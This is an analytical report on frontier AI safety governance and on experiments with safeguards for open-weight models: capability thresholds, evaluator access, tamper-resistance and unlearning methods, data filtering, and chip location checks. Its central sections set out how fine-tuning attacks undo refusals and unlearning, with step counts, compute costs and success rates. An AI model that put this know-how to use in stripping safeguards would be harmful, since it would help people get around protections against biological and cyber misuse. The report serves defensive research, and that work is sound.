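Even an accurate test comes after at least some of the training. By then the weights exist, someone could steal them, and the developer's own staff may be using the model. Testing can also be hazardous. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. Developers can test unfinished versions during training and put protections in place before a result is certain, as OpenAI did with its planning in December 2025. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, but after the break-in the company announced that it would go beyond the framework. A ban on creating a capability would still need a rule that applies before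 training, such as a compute threshold.

### Outside evaluators

Independent testers can check a company's judgement, but they often have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough to run an automated range that takes a model a few hours, but too short to design a new test or run a trial in which novices spend weeks in a laboratory.

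Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. White-box access lets evaluators see all of the internal workings and fine-tune the model, which helps them find abilities that ordinary requests would miss. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access for models that show a step change in capability or whose release depends on the results.

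Companies may hesitate to give evaluators access because an evaluator could leak trade secrets or details of the safeguards, and because supervising a long test takes staff away from other work. Charnock and colleagues argue that other industries already manage similar problems with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and a dedicated contact person. Evaluators could also work through structured access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify how much.

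Anthropic's policy instead lets outsiders check the company's reasoning, but not stop a release. When a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, at least one reviewer without financial ties to the company must see the report nearly in full and comment publicly, normally within 30 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases.

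### Developers who change their own levels

The most serious weakness of company triggers is that the company can rewrite them. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still stated a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, traces this promise to the policy's first version, under which Anthropic would pause if it could not put protections for the next level in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite turned the most demanding protections into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

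Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that pauses while others don't loses influence and lets the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delay a model past the automated-research threshold if it has a clear lead over competitors, until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also commits to delay if all relevant competitors have strong protections, until it matches them. If it has no clear lead and some competitors lack strong protections, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement, though this is where a binding trigger would matter most. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

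The automated-research threshold also moved as models approached it. In 2025 its lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming more difficult and subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 set a threshold that is much further away. It requires either a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. A separate threshold for misaligned AI applies earlier and covers some of what the old level was for.

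OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in the same month that Astra approached its top cyber level. The changes announced so far make the framework stricter. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company denies.

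Some revision is unavoidable because nobody can write a good test years in advance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 levels, called the High level for hacking vague and the Critical level extremely high. But a model reached Critical about 17 months after the framework appeared. Anthropic has also tightened some procedures by publishing Risk Reports, giving the trust more power over outside reviews, and commissioning a yearly check on whether it follows its own rules.

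Law can limit this freedom without fixing the tests. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though they choose the thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice requires the risk tiers to include at least one that the model has not reached. That is a useful form of indexing, since a company whose model passes the highest level has to define another. OpenAI's Critical rating is the top of its scale, so Astra has used up the cyber levels in the Preparedness Framework. (The company keeps separate risk tiers for legal purposes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.)

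### Compute as the filter, capability as the test

If a regulator uses compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler suggest, test results can help set the threshold. Once a model trained with C FLOP meets a capability trigger, the regulator knows that the capability requires no more than C FLOP. It could then require tests for every model above C/10 and divide that threshold by ten each year, which would keep the threshold ahead of algorithmic progress at the rate defended earlier.

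The filter would soon cover many small developers, and its cost would depend on which test it used. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at the median price cost about $2,000, a trivial amount compared with training even a modest model. Trials with human novices cost far more, so a regulator would probably reserve them for models that do well on cheaper biological questions. The regulator or an institute like AISI should run the tests itself, because if hundreds of developers had copies, the contents would leak into training data and high scores would mean little.

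Some dangerous models, especially small ones specialised in biology, would still get past the filter, so the regulator would also need a power like the EU's to designate individual models. The arrangement assumes testing comes before release. If the weights are already public, testing can still warn defenders, but any remaining protection has to be built into the weights.

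## Experiments on safeguards added after a model has learned

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned nearly everything it knows. Pre-training has already put hazardous knowledge into its weights by the time fine-tuning teaches it to refuse certain requests. Researchers have spent several years trying to make these safeguards survive once someone else holds the weights. Their methods can slow down weak tampering, but none has held up reliably under thorough testing by outsiders, and the few partial successes greatly reduced the model's general ability.

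### Why refusals are easy to undo

Refusal training changes how a model answers a harmful request but leaves the underlying knowledge in its weights, so someone who fine-tunes the model to comply has very little to teach it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) notes that such safeguards break down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once based on a batch of examples. Filters that a developer ships alongside the model are weaker still, because anyone running the model can switch them off, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out. A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose.

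### Unlearning, simulated tampering and self-destruction

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. The developer chooses a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of other text, then trains the model to do badly on the first while still doing well on the second. Several methods do this by pushing the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards random noise. Researchers usually check the result with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons, not instructions for making them. A model that has lost this knowledge should score about 25%, the rate for guessing.

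Ordinary unlearning lowers the score, but tampering reverses the effect. Casper and colleagues report that outsiders have consistently undone even the best of these methods within dozens of steps.

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, tries to fix this with meta-learning, which here means training a model according to how it will behave after someone else has trained it further. It has two stages. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method. In the second stage, the developer tampers with copies of the model for 64 steps, measures how well the hazardous knowledge stayed suppressed in those copies, and adjusts the original so that future copies would do better. The main experiments repeated this 750 times. If θ stands for the model's weights, the second stage looks for the θ that minimises

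λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after simulated tampering, and E is the average over the different simulated attacks. L_TR is a penalty that grows as the hazardous knowledge returns, and L_retain is a penalty for losing general ability. The two λs set how much each goal counts (4 and 1 in the biology experiments). The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When it rewarded a large error by the attacker's copy, the model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps of the attack and a low one afterwards. TAR instead rewards the copy for being as uncertain as possible about hazardous text, and that uncertainty lasted for all 64 steps.

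Self-destructing models allow tampering but are meant to lose their general ability in the process, so that the attacker ends up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is too impaired to be useful. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes three recent versions. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. SEAM arranges the weights so that changes that improve harmful answers make ordinary ones worse. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant replies, so that undoing this habit should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

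### What happened to TAR's 5,000 steps

In their 2024 preprint on TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that it resisted thousands of steps of tampering, and up to 5,000 in some tests. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and ran 28 attacks. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on the WMDP biology questions. The TAR model scored 24% before tampering and an average of 31.3% afterwards, while models protected by two existing unlearning methods went back up to about 58%. They reported that two of the 28 attacks defeated TAR.

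In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) then repeated three of the original attacks, using the original code and budgets of 1,000 steps. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which vary details such as the order of the training examples. In the preprint, two of the three attacks had failed completely and the third had brought the score to about 45%. These results fell within the range of the new runs, so they had not been misreported. But for all three attacks, the best of the five runs exceeded 60%, close to the level of the unprotected model. The best run is the one that matters because an attacker can repeat a failed attempt and keep the best result.

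They found the same problem with RepNoise, an unlearning-style defence. Its developers had reported that a defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In repeated runs at two of the three settings tested, the worst result was almost as harmful as the undefended model's.

Qi and colleagues also doubt that either method removes knowledge. The suppressed abilities largely returned after training that could not have taught the model the missing facts, so the facts must still have been in the weights. When they presented and marked the questions differently, an early TAR model scored above 45% in biology without any tampering. A later version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

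In the final version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) claimed resistance to "hundreds" of steps instead of thousands, and thanked Qi and several co-authors for discussions. Most of the 26 biology attacks now used 500 steps, and each result was an average of three runs.

| Safeguard | Hazardous biology score at release | Average after tampering | General knowledge at release |
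|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| LLMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| RMU (unlearning) | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR is clearly better than ordinary unlearning by this measure, though it lowers the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three weapons subjects. The average score after tampering is still misleading, because someone who wants the knowledge needs only one attack to succeed. Four of the 26 attacks brought the biology score to 60% or more, and the most effective reached 68%, almost complete recovery.

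TAR is the clearest case of a wider gap between developers' claims and outside tests. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, while the best result in outside tests is only several hundred steps. The gap looks larger than it is because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps. In the attacks Qi and colleagues repeated, each step used a batch of 32 or 64 examples, so 300 steps would have processed about 10,000 to 19,000 examples. For TAR, both figures are in steps, and the claim shrank from 5,000 to hundreds, or by about a factor of ten.

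### TamperBench

Some of the gap arises because each developer picks the tests for its own method. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of these were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, including TAR. The researchers tested each model against nine kinds of tampering, some imitating a malicious user and some a careless but well-meaning one.

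For each model and type of tampering, a program ran 40 trials to search for the most damaging settings, making 7,560 trials in total. An automated judge scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for an answer that was compliant, specific and convincing, and the average was the model's harmfulness score. Because tampering can also damage a model's general abilities, a result counted only if the tampered model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the most "harmful" version of one model had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro and would probably have been of little use to anyone.

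All 21 models failed, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model, the largest reduction among the five defences. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few users would accept such a model when the undefended one is free to download.

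Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. On the two models already trained to follow instructions, four of the defences changed average harmfulness under malicious tampering by 0.04 or less. TAR reduced it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10%, and the models were still harmful after tampering.

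The defences did better against a much weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps and to data that was only 2% harmful. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for this case, and it cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only to 0.41 on another. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, no tuned defence brought harmfulness below 0.82.

Larger models don't seem to resist tampering any better. In a smaller trial with 64 harmful training examples, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 and 0.93 on a 0-to-1 scale, slightly above their 8-billion-parameter relatives. These models are still far smaller than the leading open-weight models, and the score measures how helpful an answer looks, not whether it would work. TamperBench also covers only defences based on refusal. It is therefore strong evidence about refusals in small and medium models, but weaker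 evidence about how much real harm a tampered model could do.

### Why the protection erodes

Zloczower and colleagues give a general explanation for these failures. They examined 15 defences, 12 of them published since 2025, and found that each relies on narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some keep the model safe only while its weights stay within a certain distance of their starting values. Others ensure that hazardous text produces scrambled representations when the model is released, simulate a short attack as TAR does, or train a link between harmful answers and general failure. Nothing maintains these properties once the weights are public, so each further step of tampering can move the model beyond the changes its developer prepared for.

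The problem is worse because the developer has to finish the defence before release, and the attacker can then study it and choose how long to train. Simulating attacks of 640 steps instead of 64 may well produce a stronger defence, but the attacker can also train for longer.

To test this explanation, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models and tampered with each at three settings. Each run lasted 3,375 steps, three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. The attack stayed the same throughout, so any loss of protection came from continued training alone. In all 72 runs the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a 0-to-1 scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the most aggressive setting, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

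The models designed to self-destruct mostly failed to do so. In one run, CTRAP's harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while its general score fell only from 57% to 50%, which leaves the attacker with a usable model. The only real success was VAA, a different kind of defence, on a model called Zephyr, where harmfulness never passed 0.07 at any setting. However, the defended Zephyr started with a general score of 43%, compared with 66% for the undefended version, and VAA did much worse on other models. Even the Zephyr result may not hold, because each run used a single random seed and an attacker could train for longer than 3,375 steps.

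These results suggest that a defence needs a curve of how it behaves as tampering continues, not one score at the end. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, condense such a curve into a single number, the tamper resistance integral. If an attack lasts T steps, the integral is

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

Safety at step t is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. TRI multiplies the two scores at each step, so a model gets little credit for being safe while it is useless. The reported values lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the run. A model that stays safe for 400 steps before collapsing gets a higher TRI than one that collapses after 50, even if both end up in the same state.

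Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models for 500 steps, checking them every 100. The TAR model scored lowest, at 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text. Its safety score was very high (0.92), but its capability score was only 0.14. Guessing among four options would get 75% of the biology questions wrong, so an error rate of 92% suggests that the TAR model often failed to give a valid answer. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, which has no special defence against tampering, scored highest, at 0.358.

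The ranking is based on scores that are less informative than the curves behind them. A model that guessed every answer would score about 0.19 (0.75 × 0.25), which is higher than TAR's score and nearly matches that of one undefended Llama model. The best defended Llama scored 0.321 and a slightly newer undefended one scored 0.316, a difference too small to mean much when each test has only 100 questions.

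### What a step costs a real attacker

A successful laboratory attack sets an upper limit on a safeguard's strength, since anyone with the same skill and budget could presumably repeat it. A failed attack proves much less, because another attacker might succeed by training the model for longer or choosing better settings.

The number of training steps a safeguard resists is also a poor measure of the delay it causes. In TamperTest each step used eight passages of up to 2,048 tokens, so 500 steps on a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10^17 FLOP. One H100 chip running at a third of its peak speed would need about 20 minutes. The 5,000 steps in TAR's original claim would take a little over three hours. Larger models need more compute, but Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The difference in calendar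 delay between a safeguard that resists hundreds of steps and one that resists thousands is therefore negligible.

Skill and data may be greater obstacles than computing time. The researchers in these experiments knew the field, had suitable data and could run dozens of trials. Someone working alone with little training might pick settings that don't work and give up. This is an argument in favour of the safeguards, and their critics partly accept it. Qi and colleagues agree that a defence might be valuable if it makes attacks harder for the average attacker, even when it fails against the best one. Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, such methods can at best make undoing it sufficiently laborious.

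TAR's published results allow a rough estimate of how much this might deter attackers. Someone who tried one of the 26 biology attacks at random would have had a 15% chance of choosing one that brought the score to 60% or more. Someone who tried five different attacks would have had a 60% chance of including at least one such attack. The safeguard would therefore stop some people who try once, but not many who persist, and it would help only until someone succeeded and posted the result.

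The reply is more convincing when a developer weakens a safeguard by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service isn't trying to defeat the safeguard, won't search for the settings most likely to break it, and has no reason to share the resulting model for harmful use. In TamperBench, one defence reduced harmfulness after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but barely reduced it after malicious fine-tuning.

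Qi and colleagues suggest describing safeguards the way the American testing company Underwriters Laboratories rates safes. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could state the budget, the kinds of tampering and the number of repeated attempts that a safeguard withstood, and how much the safeguard reduced the model's general ability. Almost no developers do this yet. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

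Researchers are still trying to build stronger defences, for example by simulating larger attacks during training, as in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Tests by outsiders would have to show that such a method forces an attacker to find something scarce, not just to train for longer. Hazardous training data might be scarce enough, although Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining it is a bottleneck. This scarcity would matter most for a model that never learned the material because its developer had filtered it out of the pre-training data.

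## Experiments on keeping dangerous knowledge out during training

If a model never learned hazardous material, an attacker has to teach it that material, which takes suitable text and computing time. Developers can filter the material out of the training data. They can also use suppression, which means repeatedly training the model to do badly on hazardous text while it is still learning everything else. In experiments, both methods have withstood more adversarial fine-tuning than safeguards added after training. The extra computing time is still cheap, so most of the protection depends on how hard the text is to obtain. Filtering does little to stop a model from using hazardous information in a prompt, and it has worked better for facts about biology than for hacking skills.

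### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons.

The filter has two stages, which reduces the computation needed. The first searches each document for terms typical of research on dangerous biology. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to go on to the second stage, where a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checks the rest and removes those it judges hazardous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes everything the word search flags, including a good deal of harmless biology.

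The researchers tested the models on the WMDP biology questions. They found that a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a test of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test. They scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice test, but circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous text, lowered scores slightly more than filtering did.

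Filtering did not noticeably reduce common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. TAR, by contrast, lowered its model's general knowledge score by about ten points. However, O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original biology questions, so their models were weak for their size. A stronger model might lose more from filtering.

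Filtering protected models better than circuit breaking did once the researchers tampered with them. The researchers fine-tuned each model on hazardous biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, in four separate runs, and reported that filtering improved resistance more than tenfold over earlier safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly weakened the protection from circuit breaking. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own use is therefore unlikely to undo the safeguard by accident.

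The researchers also tried adding documents containing deliberately false biology to the training data, expecting the errors to make the true facts harder to learn. In many cases the models' scores on hazardous questions went up instead, possibly because the false documents still exposed them to the subject.

### When the prompt supplies the facts

A model trained without certain facts can still use them if they appear in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

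O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact in an abstract, but less so for a capable model that can search for hundreds of papers, compare them and explain them to a novice. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to show how much that would help.

### Filtering single tokens, and the effect of size

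*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. If a document on farming contains two sentences about a pathogen, a document filter has to keep those sentences or discard the whole document. In one version of the token filter, the model sees the flagged tokens but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too small to show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and tried to preserve ability in biology.

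For the same reduction in medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. This difference grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. The document-filtered model did only as well as one trained with about a 30th. The token-filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

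These figures describe the models at release. Larger models, by contrast, were less resistant to fine-tuning, needing a smaller share of their pre-training compute to catch up with an unfiltered model. This was true of every method Rathi and Radford tested, but resistance fell fastest for RMU, the unlearning method. At the largest size, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing the placeholder version took 13 times as many.

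They also found that token filtering makes it easier to add refusals later. After refusal training, the placeholder model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

These results depend on the classifier's accuracy. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added labelling errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat reduces the model's general ability. Rathi and Radford also warn that the benefit of size could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

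### Suppression during pre-training

Filtering leaves the removed documents unused. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) put some of them back as negative examples, again using medicine as the stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical documents that adjusted the weights to make the model's predictions worse.

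They measured resistance by fine-tuning each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and counting the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such articles. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
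| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression raised the requirement about twentyfold, from 0.10 to 2.09 million tokens. It barely affected general text prediction, but did somewhat more damage to biology than filtering alone.

The trend with model size is less encouraging than it looks. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw nine times as much text as the smallest. The fine-tuning needed to undo filtering alone, as a share of each model's training text, fell about twelvefold from the smallest model to the largest. Even with suppression, it fell from about 0.017% to 0.010%. The comparison is also inexact because they used weaker suppression on the largest model to protect its general ability.

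Suppression's lead over token filtering depends partly on the measure. On medical questions, rather than PubMed text, the two methods performed about equally by the end of the longest attack, which used 0.08% as many tokens as pre-training. One variant of suppression looked far stronger at release but lost nearly all of that extra effect in the first few steps of fine-tuning. As with TAR, a low score at release did not reliably indicate how long the protection would last.

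### Why 300 million and 0.10 million tokens are not comparable

*Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, while *DETER* reports that it failed after 0.10 million. The two experiments measured different things, so the 3,000-fold difference does not mean that one filter was 3,000 times stronger.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | *DETER* |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.03 billion in the largest model |
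| Subject removed | Biology related to weapons | Medicine |
| Measure | Answers to questions about facts | Prediction of medical articles |
| What the token count means | Length of the longest attack | Point at which the model matched an unfiltered one |

The last two rows probably matter most. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but to answer a question about a particular virus it needs the specific fact. The endpoints also differ, since Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model reached a target, whereas O'Brien and colleagues reported how long their attack ran.

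Comparisons within each experiment are safer than comparisons between them. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering outlasted circuit breaking with the same model design and attacks. In *DETER*, suppression outlasted filtering alone at every size. Neither experiment shows how many tokens it would take to restore a truly dangerous ability in a leading model.

### From tokens to hours

The usual estimate of training compute, six operations per parameter per token, also works for fine-tuning. For the attack in *Deep Ignorance* it gives

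6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

One H100 running at a third of its peak speed would take about ten and a half hours. The real runs took about 17 hours on two H200s (a newer version of the chip), or 34 chip-hours. They were probably less efficient than the estimate assumes. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, 34 chip-hours cost about $100.

The same calculation for *DETER* gives about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP with suppression, or 40 seconds on an H100, compared with 2 seconds for filtering alone. A twentyfold improvement is promising for such a simple method, but 38 extra seconds would not deter anyone. The method would become a real obstacle only if the improvement persisted in much larger models and for knowledge that is hard to find in writing.

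O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and hope the scarcity of good training text will be a greater obstacle to attackers. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting suitable text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. On those figures, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

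Their experiment also gave the attacker an advantage that a real one might lack, because the fine-tuning text came from a collection that specialists had assembled to match the subjects of the test. Someone without training in biology would struggle to choose such material and to tell whether the fine-tuned model's answers were correct. But the researchers do not know how much effort a smaller or rougher collection would take, or how well it would work. They also expect that other kinds of tampering could recover more knowledge than theirs did.

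Filtering therefore seems most useful against individuals and small groups without expertise, the people in the usual biological threat scenario. It would hardly delay a state laboratory, which already has experts.

### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied filtering to a leading open-weight model. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed its models getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although it had not set out to teach them hacking. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

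The company then compared the resulting model with a version trained without these cuts. Its internal test uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
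| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. The released model still succeeded more than twice as often as K3. Moonshot AI has since posted the weights on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page at Hugging Face. At launch, Antipov (2026) pointed out in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* that nobody knew how hard it would be to restore the lost skill.

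Moonshot had the modest goal of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to a company statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The cuts made some difference by that standard, since they moved the model from above DeepSeek's to below it. Maier adds that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard rises as the frontier advances, like the Biden administration's export rule for model weights.

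### Facts and skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific facts because they appear in only a small share of documents, which can be removed. They suggest it does not work for tendencies such as writing abusive text, because these need no special knowledge and a model can develop them from ordinary language. They tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

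Hacking is somewhere in between. It uses specific facts about known flaws and techniques, but it also relies on reading code, finding errors and persisting through a long task, which are skills that developers want in a programming assistant. A developer can't remove the material that teaches these skills without making the model worse at programming. Moonshot's results fit this explanation, as most of the gain in hacking remained after the removal of security material.

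These results are an imperfect test of filtering, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filtering came too late to remove what K3 had already learned. Filtering from the start might have achieved more. The test also gave the model the source code and a hint, so it was more like the biology questions that included an abstract in the prompt, where filtering also failed.

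The biology results may overstate how well filtering works, because the tests mainly measured factual knowledge. Making a weapon also takes planning, troubleshooting and practical laboratory skill, some of which a model could learn from harmless science. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier, which identifies text related to a subject, may miss text that builds the ability in less obvious ways. A trial comparing how much filtered and unfiltered models help novices with harmless laboratory tasks would test this more directly than further multiple-choice questions.

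## Mechanisms in AI chips: engineering studies, demonstrations and legislation

A developer who trains a model without safeguards still needs chips, and a hardware-enabled mechanism could report where those chips are or limit what they do. Some mechanisms, such as location checks, only detect violations and leave the chip working. Others, such as expiring permits, are meant to prevent violations. Detection is much closer to practical use than prevention. The evidence for both comes mostly from design analysis and small trials, with very little from attempts to defeat a working system.

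### Timing a signed reply

Modern AI chips contain a unique cryptographic key, with which they can sign a message to prove their identity. In location verification, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time limits how far away the chip can be. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives the limit as

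r = ½ρκc

Here ρ is the round-trip time, c is the speed of light and κ is the signal's speed as a fraction of c. Light covers about 300,000 km a second, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel about two-thirds as fast, which reduces the maximum distance to 1,000 km. If the server is in Singapore, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

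A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because the chip's owner can add delay but cannot remove it. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection. The scheme therefore works best if owners must show that their chips are in permitted locations, and regulators treat missing or slow replies as grounds for an inspection. Using several servers can narrow the location further. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining their distance estimates, or using records of past delays to find the most likely location.

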